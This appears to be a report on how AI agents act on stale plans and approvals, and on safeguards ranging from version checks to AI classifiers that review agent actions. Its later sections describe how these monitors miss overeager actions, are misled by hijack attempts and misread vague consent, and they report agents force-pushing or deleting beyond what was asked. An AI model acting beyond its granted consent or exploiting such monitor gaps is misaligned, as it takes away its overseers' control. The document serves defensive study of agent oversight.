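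### How quickly facts go out of date

A simple model shows how much the length of a gap matters. Suppose a fact changes at random, at an average rate r, and is as likely to change at one moment as at any other. Divide a gap of length t into n short slices. The chance of no change in one slice is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt). The chance that the fact has changed at least once is therefore

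P = 1 − exp(−rt)

| Length of gap | Example | One change an hour | One change a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 seconds | Two successive tool calls | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| 30 seconds | A person answers a prompt | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 45 minutes | A very long turn in Claude Code | 53% | 3% |
| 8 hours | An overnight run | 99.97% | 28% |

The conditions a plan assumes rarely change between two tool calls, but they nearly always change by morning. The risk from short gaps also adds up. An agent that takes 1,000 actions in a night, each 1.7 seconds after reading a fact that changes hourly, has a 38% chance of acting on an outdated fact at least once.

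Most actions depend on more than one fact. If the facts change independently, we can add their rates of change. With twenty facts that each change only once a month, the chance that at least one changes during an eight-hour run is about 20%.

Real changes don't follow the formula exactly. Prices and orders change mostly in business hours, which may make a night-time run safer than the formula suggests. An attacker who swaps a file will choose the worst moment. Some changes don't affect the plan, and a fact may change and then change back. The formula is more useful for comparing gaps than for predicting how many mistakes an agent will make.

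The gaps are likely to grow, because agents can do longer tasks. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

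METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 27-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that an agent runs unattended for 27 hours. An agent five times as fast as a person would take 5.4 hours to finish a task that takes a person 27 hours. In that time, a fact that changes once a day on average has a 20% chance of changing. If the time horizon doubles and the agent's relative speed stays the same, the chance rises to 36% for a task at the new limit. METR also designs its tasks to be self-contained, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that an agent will notice when its surroundings change.

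Some agents have no finishing time. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) covers agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. If such an agent stores a plan and never rechecks the facts, P eventually approaches 100% for any fact that can change.

### How people notice

People notice that a plan is out of date when a result surprises them, when they hear news from outside the system, or when the plan just seems old to them.

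The operators of NASA's Mars rover Opportunity usually sent it one fixed sequence of commands per Martian day, so nobody could step in during a drive. On 26 April 2005, the rover was crossing a ripple of soft sand about a third of a metre tall when its wheels dug in more than 10 centimetres, according to NASA/JPL's *Looking Back at Purgatory Dune*. The wheels kept turning for the rest of the planned distance while the rover barely moved. It stopped itself only after a turn at the end of the drive, when it detected that it had not turned properly. The team had driven over dozens of ripples before, but a rover engineer quoted in *Rover Team Tests Mars Moves on Earth* said this one seemed a little taller and steeper.

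*DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) dates the incident to May and uses it to show what the operators contributed. They noticed that the rover had moved less than expected. Although they could not fully observe the ground around it, they inferred that it was stuck in loose soil, and this explanation let them plan an escape.

By May they expected slow progress. The first careful move, about two and a half wheel rotations, gained 2.8 centimetres, which *Opportunity Begins Careful Rollout* (2005) describes as a good match for tests on Earth. In eight drives that month, the rover advanced 26 centimetres while its wheels turned enough to cover 46 metres on firm ground, according to NASA/JPL's *Slow Progress in Dune*. The rover got free in early June, after more than five weeks of planning, testing and closely monitored driving.

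The sand had presumably been soft all along, so the original plan relied on a false assumption rather than a fact that had changed. Comparing expected and actual results can reveal either problem, but the operators saw the mismatch too late to keep the wheels from digging in. Software can make the same comparison during a drive. Mars Daily reported that on a drive that autumn, an onboard check compared the rover's actual movement with its wheel rotations, found 44.5% slip against a limit of 40%, and stopped the rover after the first five metres.

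Working out the cause is harder. Molineaux and colleagues wrote an algorithm that tries to do this when an observation contradicts a prediction. It considers whether an unseen event took place, a predicted event failed to happen, or a hidden fact was different from the start. If a rover has not moved, for instance, there may have been a pit under it all along. The algorithm helped their simulated agent achieve its goals more often, but it can consider only the kinds of event its designers described to it, a limit the operators in 2005 did not have.

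Surprise also requires something to go visibly wrong. If someone renames a database column, a query that uses the old name fails with an error, but if someone puts new customers in a separate table, the old query runs normally and leaves them out. The cancelled order also ships without an error, and the customer may be the first to notice the mistake, when the parcel arrives.

People often rely on news from elsewhere to catch silent failures like these. A warehouse worker may have heard about the cancellation from the sales desk, and an accounts clerk may have read an email about the blocked vendor. During the flash crash, staff at trading firms wanted the same kind of news before deciding whether to resume trading.

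A person may also distrust a plan because of its age. Someone who finds Friday's to-do list on Monday will probably check that it still applies before acting on it, even if they haven't heard of any change. This is sensible because P rises with t. Experience also gives people a rough idea of r, so they know that a share price from ten minutes ago needs checking more urgently than a street address from last year.

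### How people miss it

A reviewer who sees only a permission prompt may have none of these clues. The action has not run yet, so there is no unexpected result to notice. "Ship this order" looks the same whether the plan behind it came from version 3 of the requirement or version 4. In the 30 unchecked workflows that Chen and colleagues ran, the plans named the requirement but had no link to the stored version behind them, so even a careful reviewer could not have seen from the plan that it was stale. The reviewer could look up the order and find the cancellation, but doing that for every prompt would repeat much of the agent's work.

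Asking for approval also lengthens the gap between reading a fact and acting on it. If the fact changes hourly, a 30-second wait raises the chance of acting on an outdated value from 0.05% to nearly 1%. If the prompt appears at 6 p.m. and the person answers at 9 the next morning, even a fact that changes once a day has a 46% chance of having changed. Approval more than makes up for the wait if the person checks current conditions before answering, but approving by reflex only adds delay.

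The approval can also become outdated. Zhang and colleagues treat an approval as current only if it comes from the designated source, refers to the present state of the task and has not been used before. Many everyday approvals fail this test by design. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" approves every later use of a command, whatever has changed since. That does little harm if the command lists files. But suppose a developer gives standing permission for a command that publishes a website to a test server, and a colleague later points the same command at the live site. The permission still applies, so the agent can publish to the live site even though no one approved that.

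## Checking a plan's assumptions at the moment of action

A standing permission to publish a website is dangerous because nobody checks where the command now points. Software can check this just before each step runs. This is called revalidation, and it goes back at least to 1972, when a robot-planning program called PLANEX attached conditions to the steps of a plan and tested them as the plan ran.

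### The next step or the whole plan

Execution monitoring means checking during a run whether things are going according to plan. Lascarides's lecture slides, *Planning and acting in the real world*, distinguish two forms. Action monitoring checks whether the next step can run, and plan monitoring checks whether the rest of the plan can still succeed. If either check fails, the system replans, usually by repairing the old plan.

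The difference shows up even in a three-step plan, adapted here from Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*. An agent with a van has to fetch goods from a market and take them to a depot:

| Step | What the step needs | What the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the market | Open road to the market | Open road to the market, goods in stock, open road to the depot |
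| 2. Buy the goods | Van at the market, goods in stock | Van at the market, goods in stock, open road to the depot |
| 3. Drive to the depot | Open road to the depot | Goods in the van, open road to the depot |

Suppose the market sells out before the agent leaves. With action monitoring, the agent finds the road open, drives to the market and only then discovers that it can't buy anything. With plan monitoring, it finds the problem before setting off and can choose another market.

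Action monitoring can also miss a problem completely. If someone steals the goods from the van after step 2, the agent still drives to the depot because the road is open, and it delivers nothing.

The right-hand column comes from working backwards from the goal, a method planning researchers call regression. The goal is to have the goods at the depot, so before step 3 they must be in the van. Step 2 puts them in the van, so before step 2 they only need to be in stock. Driving to the market doesn't change the stock, so the same condition applies before step 1.

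Fritz and McIlraith give a general version of the PLANEX procedure. The agent looks for the latest step whose right-hand conditions all hold, and runs it. If no step qualifies, it replans. This also lets the agent skip steps that are no longer needed. For example, if a colleague has already loaded the goods, the agent skips the purchase and drives to the depot.

A plan can also remain possible but stop being the best one. When the price of flight A rose from $210 to $260, the agent could still buy the ticket, so the plan would have passed a check of whether it still worked. Fritz and McIlraith handle this by storing the alternatives the planner considered and recalculating them when a relevant fact changes. For example, if driving to Market 1 costs $10 and its goods cost $5 apiece, while driving to Market 2 costs $20 and its goods cost $4 apiece, Market 1 is cheaper for 8 items, at $50 against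 $52. Market 2 becomes cheaper if the order grows to 15 items, at $80 against $85.

In 2,574 simulated changes to shopping plans like this one, their method was on average about 200 times as fast as planning again from scratch. It confirmed that the old plan was still the best in 1,785 cases and found that the plan no longer worked in 105. In the other 684 it called for a new plan, though 340 of those didn't need one. Most changes didn't matter, so replanning after every one would have wasted most of the effort.

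All this requires a formal description of what each action needs and what it changes. An AI agent's plan is usually just text, so the agent's developers have to find another way to identify what the plan depends on.

### Links from a plan to its inputs

Chen and colleagues built PlanFence to prevent failures like the cancelled order that ships anyway. In this system, every version of a stored fact has a permanent ID. When a planning agent stores a plan, the application attaches the IDs of the records it gave the planner, so the model never has to identify which ones it relied on.

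The check runs when an agent is about to take an action that the application has marked as protected:

1. PlanFence notes which version of each declared fact the acting agent holds (C).
2. It follows the plan's links back to the version the planner used (F), passing through any records in between, such as a colleague's review.
3. It asks each fact's owner for the current version (H).
4. It releases the action only if F = C = H for every declared fact.
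5. Otherwise it fetches whatever has changed, requests one new plan and checks again. If the versions still disagree, or if a link is missing, it blocks the action.

For the cancelled order, F doesn't match C and H, so the agent has to replan with the cancellation in front of it.

Chen and colleagues tested which part of this matters using an existing checker, S-Bus, which compares the versions an agent has read with the current ones. When the same session made the plan and acted on it, S-Bus detected all 30 conflicts. When a second agent inherited the plan, S-Bus detected none of the 30, because that agent had read only the new requirement. Once the researchers supplied the versions the planner had used, S-Bus detected all 30 again, which showed that it had lacked only the record of what the plan was based on. PlanFence, which recovers that record from the links, detected 29 of 30 conflicts;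 the remaining trial timed out while starting up.

In 30 live workflows with one change inserted after planning, agents using PlanFence completed every task correctly, as did agents using a comparison system that kept all records in one shared store. PlanFence also passed the new requirement to the auditing agent, which kept the auditor from undoing correct actions. The auditors still repeated correct actions 10 times. This did no harm in the test, but in real use it might, for example, send a customer two parcels.

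These tests changed only facts that the application had declared. They show that the mechanism works, but not what share of stale plans it would catch in a real business.

### When to check and when to announce

The alternative to checking before each action is to announce every change to every agent as soon as it happens. Chen and colleagues compared the delays for five agents on a simulated mobile network, with one declared fact per action:

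| Changes per action | Delay per action when announcing every change | Delay per action with PlanFence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms |
| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms |

PlanFence has to contact a fact's owner before every action, even if nothing has changed, so its delay stays between 143 and 237 ms. Announcing changes adds no delay when nothing changes, but the delay grows with every change. Announcing is quicker when there is no more than about one change per action.

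A simple model of the message traffic shows what moves the threshold. Let ρ be the number of changes per action, N the number of agents and a the size of one announcement. Each change goes to N − 1 other agents, so announcing takes ρ(N − 1)a per action. If an action depends on d declared facts and each query takes q, checking takes dq. Checking therefore sends less data when

ρ > dq / ((N − 1)a)

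Checking compares better with announcing when there are more agents, and worse when there are more declared facts. A company whose delivery rules change once a month should probably announce the changes, while an agent that trades on prices should check them when it trades. A model call took about 0.6 seconds in the live workflows. PlanFence's delay was less than half of that at every rate of change, while announcing 16 changes per action took about as long as two model calls.

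Facts that change very quickly cause a different problem, because the new plan may be out of date by the time it is ready. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the requirement at random moments during an artificial replanning delay. An agent with only one replan should succeed when no change arrives during the delay. By the formula for outdated facts, the chance of that is exp(−rt), which predicts the results well:

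| Replanning time | Changes per second | Predicted completions out of 30 | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 | 23 | 22 |
| 2 seconds | 0.25 | 18 | 16 |
| 1 second | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 seconds | 2 | Fewer than 1 | 0 |

When only an unrelated fact changed, the agents completed all 30 tasks. In the worst case, allowing more replans would help little, because about 98% of attempts would fail. The agent would need to replan faster or base its plan on something that changes less often, such as a price limit instead of a price.

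### Shorter gaps and conditional writes

A single agent that reads a calendar and then books a free slot has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Lilienthal and Hong identified 56 tasks with this gap by hand, looking for an early call that reads something and a later call that assumes it hasn't changed. Software was much worse at finding the gaps. A language model labelled risky pairs of tools from their descriptions, and a monitor that watched for those pairs detected 25% of the gaps in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.

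The likely reason is that tool descriptions don't show how a task uses the tools. Reading a calendar and then creating an event is risky if the event needs a free slot, but not if the user only wanted a summary of the week first.

Rewriting users' requests to discourage plans with a gap between checking a fact and acting on it hardly helped, reducing the number of such plans from 55 to 53. Merging the two calls into one tool did help, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. In the simulated version of Slack, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions in a night, each relying on a fact that changes hourly, the chance of acting on an outdated fact at least once falls from 38% to about 2%.

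Merging works only if ordinary code can decide what to do with the first result, as in "book 3 p.m. if it is free" but not "read these emails and answer the most urgent." When Lilienthal and Hong combined all three defences, the share of runs containing a gap fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 56 tasks out of 66, so the size of the overall improvement is uncertain.

Databases can close the gap completely with a version check before commit, which Chen and colleagues trace to a 1981 paper by Kung and Robinson. For example, the agent reads version 12 of the calendar and then sends the instruction "book 3 p.m. if the calendar is still at version 12". The calendar system checks the version and makes the booking as one indivisible operation. If a colleague has since booked something, the calendar is at version 13, so the system rejects the request and the agent has to read the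 calendar again. The check adds almost no overhead unless there is a conflict.

This works only if the service supports conditions of this kind and the fact to be checked is in the same system that carries out the action. A calendar can reject a booking because the calendar has changed, but an email service can't stop a message because a contract has changed in another company's database.

Retrying an action also assumes that the first attempt failed. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a second request would then pay the bill twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper around the agent's tools that checks whether the intended result already exists before allowing a retry. This check is needed only after an unclear response, and the model needs no changes.

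### Approvals tied to the facts behind them

EffectMatch, from Zhang and colleagues, keeps approvals up to date, as the methods so far do for plans. It ties each approval to its source, the state of the task, the version of the plan and one particular execution. If the company blocks the vendor of invoice 4711 after approving the payment, the approval is no longer valid. An execution also uses up its approval as it starts, so a program that crashes and restarts can't use the same approval to pay twice.

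EffectMatch then checks the result. The application specifies in advance exactly what may change, for example the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". Where the database allows it, EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, compares it with the approved result and makes it permanent only if the two match. If the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved, EffectMatch cancels both the notification and the status change.

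Zhang and colleagues wrote approvals for 15 tasks and introduced faults such as missing records and altered values. EffectMatch rejected all 144 results that differed from the approval and accepted all 45 fault-free runs. In another test, the results were correct but the approvals belonged to a different execution. EffectMatch rejected all 45 of those runs, but accepted all 45 when the relevant check was removed.

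EffectMatch adds little computing time. It added about 1 ms to typical simulated business tasks, and checking a database's configuration raised the time for a short operation from 13 to 29 ms. The human work is a larger burden, because someone has to specify the permitted result in advance. Zhang and colleagues did this by hand for the 15 tasks. For a wider set of 206 tasks, they used the saved results of correct runs, which a company doing a task for the first time would not have. EffectMatch also can't hold back changes made by most outside services, so it can only compare the result afterwards and stop further work.

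Another difficulty is deciding which changes should cancel an approval. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that may approve insurance claims under $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The paper's system records all the facts used in a decision and cancels the approval if any of them changes. The approval stays cancelled even if the estimate later returns to $4,800.

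In five test cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, a version that reacted to every change made 74 repeat decisions and needlessly cancelled five approvals, while the selective version did neither. The selective version can still be overcautious. In one case it held up a harmless payment because the amount had changed, although the new amount was within the same limit.

In 42 scripted cases, the selective system identified all 15 approvals that had become outdated, while a system that never rechecked identified none. This is weak evidence, because the second system could not have found any, and Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases themselves. The increase in human review is more informative, with the number of actions sent to a person rising from 5 to 14 out of 43. If reviewers pay less attention as prompts become more frequent, this increase will undo some of the benefit of catching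 outdated approvals.

### Detecting a stale plan without a list

In the methods described so far, a person or a system has to record what a plan or approval depends on. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small neural network to judge whether a plan is out of date. A language model writes a long plan for a team of characters in a video game. As the plan runs, the network receives the characters and objects involved in the remaining steps, their current state, and how that state has changed. It then estimates the probability that the plan needs replacing. If the estimate passes a threshold, the language model writes a new plan.

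One of the games is Overcooked, in which two cooks make and deliver soup. To disrupt the cooks, the researchers made them drop what they were holding, moved them around and scattered the contents of pots. On one kitchen layout, the fully trained system completed 94% of tasks with the detector and 82% without it, though the margins of error overlap. Replanning at fixed intervals was far worse, at 24%, because new plans kept interrupting half-finished work. When nothing disrupted the cooks, the detector made no difference.

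The results were similar in Honor of Kings, a more complex battle game. The system succeeded 86% of the time with the detector, 71% without it, and 73–77% with replanning at fixed intervals. So replanning too often can be nearly as bad as never replanning, and sometimes much worse.

Unlike an office, a game gives the detector a complete list of objects and a number for each of their properties. The detector also works with probabilities, so a lower threshold catches more stale plans but also causes more needless replanning. Comparing version numbers avoids this trade-off for the facts it covers.

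*StateWise* (2026) describes a check on a coding agent's memory. In its example, the agent is about to overwrite the history of a branch, a separate line of work on the code. The agent's memory lists the branch as unprotected, but it is now protected. The system checks the branch's status before the command runs, corrects the memory for later tasks and has the agent replan.

### Changes after the check

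A fact can still change after PlanFence checks it and before the action takes effect. PlanFence released 252 actions while Chen and colleagues were changing requirements during replanning. In one of them, an input changed about 9 ms after its owner had confirmed it and before the action took effect. PlanFence also contacts the owners of different facts at slightly different times, so the versions it checks may never all have been current at once.

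For most purposes this risk is small. If a fact changes once an hour on average, the chance of a change in any 9 ms is about 1 in 400,000. If that is still too risky, the system can lock the data. In its database tests, EffectMatch locks the relevant tables so that nothing else can change them until it has finished.

Locks don't help with effects that take time outside the database. In one of the 15 outdated approvals that Bhadane and colleagues scripted, the change came after the system sent the instruction but before the outside service finished carrying it out. The only remedy was to compensate for the effect afterwards. Similarly, a customer may cancel an order when the parcel is already on the lorry, and no check before dispatch could have caught the cancellation.

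### Facts nobody declared

The bigger problem is a change in a fact that isn't on the list. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a product after an agent has planned to ship it. The customer's requirement hasn't changed, so the recorded, held and current versions all agree, and PlanFence releases the shipment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changes to an undeclared input go unchecked. Bhadane and colleagues likewise warn that a missing dependency lets an outdated approval stand.

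Developers can declare more facts, but never all of them. McCarthy calls this the qualification problem in *Circumscription*. To cross a river in a rowboat, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. You could keep adding conditions until the rule was practically useless, and someone would still think of another. A rule for starting a car has the same problem, because the car won't start if there is a potato in the exhaust pipe.

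Drivers don't check the exhaust pipe before every journey, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to. They assume that the only obstacles are the ones they have reason to believe in, and McCarthy proposed a formal method for this kind of reasoning, called circumscription. The assumption works well as long as people drop it when they learn of a new obstacle. PlanFence in effect makes the same assumption about every undeclared fact, but it cannot drop it because its comparison doesn't include news of the recall.

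A language model can do better, since nobody has to give it a rule against shipping recalled products. But it has to receive the news and connect it to the plan. *STALE* (2026), which studies agents' memories of their users, points out that new information often makes an old belief invalid without contradicting it. For example, a user who says "I've just started a job in Toronto" hasn't mentioned their delivery address, but the agent now has good reason to doubt the London address it has stored. In the paper's method, a language model checks whether new information undermines older entries, including those on other subjects. If an old value is no longer safe to use and the new information doesn't supply a replacement, the model marks the current value as unknown. An agent could then look up the address or ask for it before sending anything.

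This still covers only information that reaches the agent. People at work take in a lot of information that nobody selected for the task, such as a colleague's remark, a headline or an odd smell from a machine, and they can see that it matters without having been told to look for it. Developers would have to choose which sources to connect to give software the same chance, and they can't foresee every relevant source or fact. Unprompted noticing is therefore probably the hardest part of a person's contribution to replace.

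People don't reliably notice such changes either. A reviewer who approves prompts by reflex won't think of the recall, and none of these studies measures how often people notice such changes unprompted. Once somebody has noticed a recall, though, developers can add product recalls to the declared facts, and the software can catch the next one by itself.

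## Software that approves or blocks actions in a person's place

A version check can confirm that a calendar hasn't changed since an agent read it, but not that the user wanted the meeting. That takes judgement, which coding agents increasingly get from a second AI model that reviews their actions. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three tiers:

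1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, always run. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one for a code formatter.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without review, because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that either allows the action or blocks it. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

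Auto mode suspends the user's broad permission rules, such as one that allows any Python command. Those rules would otherwise let the commands that could do the most damage run without going through the classifier.

The classifier has two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, it rereads the same material and reasons step by step before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second one runs only occasionally.

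By default, the classifier has more than twenty rules about what to block, covering actions such as mass deletion and changes to live systems. The user can override most of them by asking for the exact action, but not the rule against sending sensitive data outside. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, while "force-push this branch" does. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

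### Fewer needless blocks, more misses

In March 2026, Anthropic reported error rates on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would accept.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
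| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage would have blocked, so it reduces both needless and correct blocks. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about 19 of them and about 850 harmless ones. With both stages, auto mode would stop about 17 dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would therefore let through about two more dangerous actions and avoid about 810 needless blocks.

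The second stage also separates dangerous actions from harmless ones better, rather than just being more lenient. The sensitivity measure d′ rises from about 2.9 to about 3.6, though the comparison is rough because the catch rates and false positive rates come from different sets of actions.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how users would respond to the extra 810 blocks. OpenAI accepted a similar loss for its automatic code reviewer, reasoning that people bypass a noisy system. That could realistically happen with Claude Code, where a quarter of interactive sessions already start with permission checks off.

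The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, with 9 misses, and the margin of error runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any harm that nobody noticed. If such harm is also harder for software to spot, the true miss rate is higher.

It is hard to tell from the number of blocks how many were justified. At the company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would have a 10% chance of at least one block.

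### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code), and the agent prepares a force-push. The classifier correctly identifies the force-push but treats the request as permission for it. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one.

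EffectMatch avoids this problem by tying each approval to one execution with a specified result, but someone has to specify that result. A classifier instead has to infer from ordinary conversation how far the user's consent extends. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Under the current rules, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user approving a dangerous action must name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the target branch of a force-push. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. A model still has to apply these rules, and it may misread the user's consent.

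Auto mode did much worse when researchers deliberately made the scope of consent unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, run in April before Anthropic's later improvements. The researchers wrote 128 requests for work on deploying and running software. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open which systems the agent could touch, how much it could change or how much risk was acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those it should have stopped.

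This shows that the miss rate depends heavily on how precisely people say what they want. It is consistent with the 17%, because most real requests are probably clearer than these. Also, many of the risky actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. Version control can reverse such an edit, but only if someone notices it, and a program may have used the altered file by then.

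### Harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested. The sessions came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Comparing the risk of ordinary sessions would require multiplying each figure by the share of sessions flagged in that mode, which the announcement does not include. If 1% of sessions were flagged in each mode, there would be 63 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 24 with auto mode. If 1% were flagged with manual approval and 3% with auto mode, the figures would be 63 and 72. Auto mode would have the higher rate if its sessions were more than about 2.6 times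 as likely to be flagged as those with manual approval.

The two rates could easily differ. A session may look suspicious because the agent attempted something dangerous, even if auto mode blocked it. Such sessions would rightly lower auto mode's percentage, because auto mode prevented the harm. But auto mode sessions may also run longer and attract more flags for trivial reasons, which would lower the percentage without making anyone safer. Both groups also exclude any harm that the safety systems missed. The comparison is therefore suggestive, but it can't be used to measure how much harm auto mode prevents.

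### What the classifier can't see

Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. In the standard design, Anthropic withholds from the classifier the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to sway its decision, for instance by falsely claiming to have created a file it is trying to delete. The classifier also doesn't see the results of the agent's actions, so hostile text in a web page or file can't influence it directly. A separate check screens that text before the agent reads it.

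Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced its decisions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The drawback is that a reviewer that doesn't see tool results generally can't tell whether a fact is current. In the case of the cancelled order, the classifier could read the instruction to ship but not the order record, so it couldn't detect the cancellation.

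Anthropic also accepts that if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a list from one it made up. Likewise, if the agent looks up whether a code repository is public, the classifier doesn't see the answer, because it is a tool result. In Anthropic's example, the user may have to state in a message that the repository is public before the classifier can use that fact.

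Anthropic has since closed one gap of this kind. Some commands in Git, the version-control program, discard changes that a developer hasn't yet saved to the project's history. Just before such a command runs, Claude Code now checks whether there are any unsaved changes and gives the result to the classifier. This lets the classifier recognize that a command that was harmless at 9:00, when there was nothing to discard, may be destructive at noon, after the developer has started new work. The check revalidates a single fact, and because Claude Code gets it directly from the repository, the agent can't misreport it.

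Developers can give the classifier other facts by writing a small program that attaches a note to a tool result, such as "this order was cancelled at 9:20". When a fact is missing, the classifier can also default to the safer decision. For example, if a command would delete an entire folder but identifies the folder only by a variable whose value the classifier can't see, auto mode blocks the command until the agent writes out the exact location.

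More context generally seems to help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode with synthetic attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, including the state of the repository and whether it was public. The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

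### Auto-review and the sandbox around it

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review but relies first on a sandbox, which limits what the agent's programs can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the operating system enforces these limits on the user's computer. By default, Codex has no network access and can typically change files only in its current workspace. Codex works freely within those limits, and Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond them.

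Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

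With manual approval, 720 of these actions would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, only 3 did.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Some of the 0.9% it refused may have been correct refusals rather than false positives, because users approve some dangerous actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Auto mode caught 83%, but its 52 test actions came from real sessions, so we can't conclude that Auto-review is better.

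Auto-review receives more information than auto mode's classifier does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists tool results and the agent's visible messages among its inputs, though not the agent's private reasoning. The reviewer can also do read-only lookups, but rarely does. For example, it could see that an order was cancelled if Codex had read a record showing this, but it would have to check the record again to detect a cancellation made after Codex read it.

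A reviewer that sees more also sees more text that could mislead it. OpenAI found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and warns users not to treat it as a guarantee of security.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer. Nearly all the difference therefore comes from the agents rather than the reviewers, so the test does not settle which design is safer.

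### What fixed limits can and can't do

A sandbox can be effective without interpreting the situation. If an agent has no network access, it can't send a confidential file to an outside server, whatever the user seemed to consent to. Fixed permission rules work similarly. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule blocks a matching command before it reaches the classifier, and an "ask" rule sends a matching command to a person even in auto mode.

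Fixed rules also last longer than instructions given in conversation. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", auto mode's classifier should block deployments until the user withdraws the instruction. But the instruction exists only as a message, and when a session gets too long for the model's memory, Claude Code condenses the conversation, which can remove the message and end the protection. Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule if they need a firm guarantee.

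Sandboxes take work to maintain because each new capability needs configuring and tasks that need the network require exceptions. Internally, OpenAI keeps lists of expected and blocked network destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It advises users to allow specific safe commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, instead of having Auto-review repeatedly approve the same routine requests.

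Many sensible rules can't be written as fixed permissions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files. An automated count suggested that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, but a check by human annotators indicated that this was too high. For rules about authorisation and approval, the automated figure was 6.9%.

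A permission rule can match a command, a file's location or a web address, but many written rules depend on something else. "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, and a rule that one part of a program may read certain data but never write it depends on what the code does. A model can at least try to judge file contents and code behavior.

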